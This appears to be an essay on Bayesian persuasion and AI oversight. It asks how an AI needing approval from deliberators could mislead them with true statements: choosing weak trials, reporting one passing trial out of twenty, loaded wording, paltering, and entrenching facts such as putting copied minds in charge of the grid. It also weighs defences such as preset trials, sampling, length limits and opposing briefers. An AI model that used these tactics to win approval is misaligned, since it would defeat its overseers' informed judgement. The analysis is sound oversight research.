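The prosecutor can't raise the conviction rate above 60%, because a rational person's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to the belief they started with. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this *Bayes plausibility*, and prove that it is the only limit on the beliefs an honest party can produce. If the judge convicts a share *c* of defendants, and needs a belief in guilt of at least 0.5 to convict, then 0.5*c* can't exceed 0.3, so *c* can't exceed 0.6.

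The test doesn't make the judge more accurate. Without it, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With it, the judge is right about the 40% who are not flagged and half of the 60% who are, which is also 70% of the time.

The prosecutor gains because the judge acquits by default. Evidence of innocence doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted anyway, while evidence of guilt leads to a conviction whenever it raises the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty to at least 50%.

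### Approving an AI's plan

Suppose an AI wants to pause all the copied minds for ten years and use their computers for something else. It aims to get approval from deliberators in an AI-free world. The deliberators think there is a 30% chance that the pause would do the copies no lasting harm, and they will approve it if a briefing raises this to 50%. The AI may run one trial before it writes the briefing, and it must report the result truthfully.

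It could pause a few copies for a year and examine them thoroughly, or it could pause them for an hour. A harmless plan would pass either trial, but an hour may be too short for some kinds of damage to appear. For 1,000 plans like this one, of which 300 are harmless, the deliberators would approve:

| Trial | Harmless plans approved | Harmful plans approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
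| Detects all harm | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Misses the harm in three of every seven harmful plans | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The AI will shorten the trial until it gets the result in the last row. Half of the plans the deliberators approve are then harmful, even though every sentence they read was true.

The deliberators can protect themselves by demanding more certainty. If they approve a plan only when the chance that it is harmless is at least *t*, the AI can win approval for at most 0.3/*t* of its plans. With *t* at 90%, that is about 333 plans, of which 33 are harmful. This is a big improvement, but it requires the deliberators to know what the trial could detect and how many trials there were.

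In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor can't hide a result after seeing it, but an AI that writes its own briefings may be able to. If a harmful plan has a one in ten chance of passing any single trial, it has about an 88% chance of passing at least one of twenty independent trials. The AI could accurately describe a trial the plan passed and leave out the other nineteen.

### Selecting, wording and arranging the facts

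The AI can influence deliberators through its wording as well as its choice of facts. When a thousand copies merge into one mind, the AI could write in its briefing that 999 running programs have ended, or that the memories of a thousand people live on together. Both descriptions are accurate, but deliberators who read only the first would probably be more worried.

The prosecutor can't make a defendant guilty, but an AI that acts in the world for twenty years can also change the facts that a briefing reports. Suppose that in year 10 it puts copied minds in charge of the electricity grid. In year 20, the deliberators consider whether to switch the copies off. They learn that this would cut power to every hospital, so they vote to keep the copies running. Their briefing may be complete and neutral, and may even explain that the AI gave the copies this job to secure that vote. The deliberators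 may resent this and still vote the same way, because the hospitals need electricity.

This kind of influence makes the verdict riggable, just as the child could rig their career by choosing which parent to ask. It is also hard to prohibit, because some of it is what people want from an AI. An AI that needs approval for a ten-year pause might find a way to make the pause safe, and would then deserve the approval. In the grid case, the AI has only made the consequences of refusing worse. A rule about what goes into briefings can't separate these cases, because in both the briefing just describes what the AI did.

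### Experiments on AI persuasion

Actual readers are less rational than the judge, so experiments are a better guide to how much selection and wording matter in practice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts and evidence.

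Models that used facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral appeals did worse than this basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, while each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. This suggests that an AI writing a briefing would influence readers more through the facts it supplies than through clever wording.

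Many of these facts were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. But the errors don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make up facts, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. If that holds generally, an AI would lose little influence if it stopped making false claims.

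Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly how much persuasive power an AI loses when it has to be truthful, and found that it loses quite a lot. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued that it was true. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When the model had no rule about accuracy, the conversations raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, with 818 participants, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points.

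Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, where the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out accurate facts.

The remaining effect is more worrying. About 6% of the model's claims were still false despite the instruction, but even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief rose by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues describe the method as paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model picked out suggestive facts, left out context and put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Most of the evidence contradicts the theories it was arguing for, whereas an AI arguing for a pause of the copied minds might have many more true facts to support its case.

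Telling an AI to inform people instead of persuading them may not help either. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Two experiments with 2,193 people changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief still fell about as much when the AI was told only to inform, when participants were warned that it would try to change their minds, and when they read a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI could not use evidence and reasoning.

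This is good news about people, since it means they respond to reasons. But it also means that a deliberator can't assume a briefing is safe because its tone is purely informative. A warning might work better if it gives people grounds for distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports the effect in its title, and the model in that experiment was told not to fabricate evidence or deceive.

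Facts don't always make an AI more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a study of 19,145 people, reused the information instruction from the British experiments. In the study's first experiment, the instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but GPT-4.1 less so. GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking its side fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Across all four models, the instruction made no clear difference, and each model still moved opinion more than campaign advertisements did.

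A reader's opinion may also be a poor guide to what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with an AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Across 14,779 people, they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behavior most. Giving a verdict is partly an act, like signing a petition, so designers can't be sure a briefing is harmless just because the deliberators' stated opinions barely changed.

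### Choosing the questions and the sample

The AI gained its 300 harmful approvals by choosing the trial, so the obvious remedy is for somebody else to choose it. Designers in year 0 could set the questions, the data that will answer them and the tests the AI must run. The AI then couldn't shorten the trial to an hour or report only the one success in twenty. Scientists do something similar when they register their methods before collecting data, as the researchers did in most of these persuasion experiments.

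Questions that designers choose in year 0 would go out of date. The designers wouldn't have known to ask about merging, or perhaps even about copied minds. They could ask something broader, such as whether anything in the world objects to how it is treated, but the AI could get round that question, as it could get round Cindy's function, by making copies that never object. The deliberators could instead choose the questions after reading a short introduction to the actual world, which would keep them up to date. But somebody has to write the introduction, and it will affect what the deliberators think to ask.

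Random sampling would prevent the AI from choosing which copies the deliberators see. A simple program could pick 200 copies and a week from each one's life at random, then send the deliberators full records of those weeks. The AI wouldn't know in advance which copies or weeks the program would pick, so it couldn't prepare a few contented copies for display. To make a good impression, it would have to make most of the copies contented, or at least make them appear so.

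Sampling works well for common facts and badly for rare ones. If one copy in 10,000 is in terrible pain, a sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including such a copy. The program would need to sample about 30,000 copies to have a 95% chance. Most deliberators would want to know about the pain, so they'd also need a way to search for unusual cases, and whoever searches would again be selecting which facts they see.

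Designers also have to decide what to sample from. A random fact about the world is most likely to be about the position of some molecule, so the program needs a list of things that matter. If the list contains only running copies, it leaves out those the AI has already stopped.

### Shorter briefings

A limit on length seems promising because so much of AI's advantage comes from volume. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, describe the contest in which coached debaters could tie with a slowed-down AI. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the restricted one wrote about 55 words and took about a minute and a half. The restrictions cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

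The limit reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points from about 14, so most of it remained. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no weakening when they roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. A limit may therefore reduce an AI's influence to that of a skilled human persuader, which is still substantial.

A short briefing also makes it easier for the AI to select only favorable facts. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant facts about the copies, and half of them support the AI's plan. A briefing of 900 facts has to include at least 400 unfavorable ones, but a briefing of ten can leave them all out. A short briefing is safer only if someone other than the AI chooses the facts.

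Long briefings have their own dangers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information", unable to work out what matters most. Their participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These people typically had 15 minutes, though, while deliberators could have years. They could check each claim against the others and reread passages that had seemed convincing. Waiting might help too. When the researchers followed up with participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Deliberators who waited a year after reading the briefing to vote might escape most of its influence, but they might also forget the facts they needed from it.

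### Opposing briefers

In court, the defence can call its own witnesses, so the court doesn't rely on an honest prosecutor alone. Deliberators could likewise hear from a second AI that wants them to reject the plan. This would help with the 600 plans that passed the one-hour trial, of which 300 are harmless and 300 harmful. The second AI could run a further test that proves one harmless plan harmless and reveals nothing about the rest. Just under half of the remaining 599 plans (299) are harmless, so the deliberators reject all of those.

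The opponent's answer is as honest and as manipulative as the original briefing, and it leads the deliberators to reject 299 good plans. But an AI that expects this answer will not use the one-hour trial. It does better with a trial that detects all harm, which secures 300 approvals that no further evidence can overturn. The deliberators then learn the truth about every plan, even though neither AI has that as a goal.

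Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study a more general case and find that greater competition tends to increase the amount of information revealed. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* offers some laboratory support. It compared one persuader with two competing ones who revealed information in turn. A single persuader used a noisy test, as the theory predicts, and the other player followed its suggestion. Two persuaders revealed more in total, and the first relied less on the noisy test.

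Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that each side can run any test it likes, including tests that build on the other side's. An opponent of the pause would therefore need its own access to the copies, which the first AI may control. The two sides must also disagree about the point at issue. If both AIs want the copies' computers and differ only about how to use them, neither has a reason to look for evidence that the pause is harmful.

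Unequally matched briefers are another problem with real readers. In the contests with debaters, how many claims a side made predicted its effect better than how many accurate claims it made. An AI with a weaker case could win by making claims faster, so opposing briefers probably need equal length limits as well as equal access.

Competition does help against paltering, because an opponent can supply the missing context. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation corrected the false claims the AI had made in support of a theory, and belief in the theory ended up lower than at the start. But in that case there were specific false claims to correct. A briefing containing only true statements would be harder to correct, and it would be harder still to argue with the hospitals' need for electricity, which both sides would have to report.

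### Vetted papers and a weekend of argument

The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues have spent decades briefing ordinary people on difficult questions. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and take the same survey again in private. They don't have to reach agreement, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

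Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on a poll called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end. Participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. For each proposal, the briefing papers gave the strongest evidence-backed arguments on both sides. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the papers for balance and accuracy. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions but received no papers and joined no discussions.

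The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of one party had started at one end of an 11-point scale and at least 15% of the other party at the opposite end, and most of the others who took a side were on the same side as their party's extreme. The deliberators changed their views substantially, which reduced the division between the parties, and supporters of each party felt much less hostile towards the other.

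The vetted papers' contribution is hard to isolate because the control group missed the whole weekend. Fishkin and colleagues say that when earlier polls separated the parts, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This may be because balanced papers push readers in both directions, unlike an AI that argues for one side. If so, vetting does limit a briefing's influence, and designers would also have to protect the discussions and expert panels as carefully as the text.

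Balance is also harder to judge when participants know little about the subject. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a publications page from a Stanford research centre, describes a controlled deliberative event on the use of AI in decision-making. Participants became more supportive after learning about concrete uses. They may have replaced vague fears with facts, but different examples might have produced a different result. Organisers also choose which proposals to discuss. In Dallas, they used proposals that presidential candidates and other policymakers were already promoting.

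The main difficulty for deliberators in an AI-free world is finding people to vet their briefings. A committee from their own world would be free of the AI's influence and could object to loaded words or one-sided arguments, but it couldn't check any claims about the copies. A committee from the actual world could check those claims, and its members could disagree as strongly as the experts in Dallas did. But they would have spent twenty years living with the AI, and some might be copies it had chosen to make.
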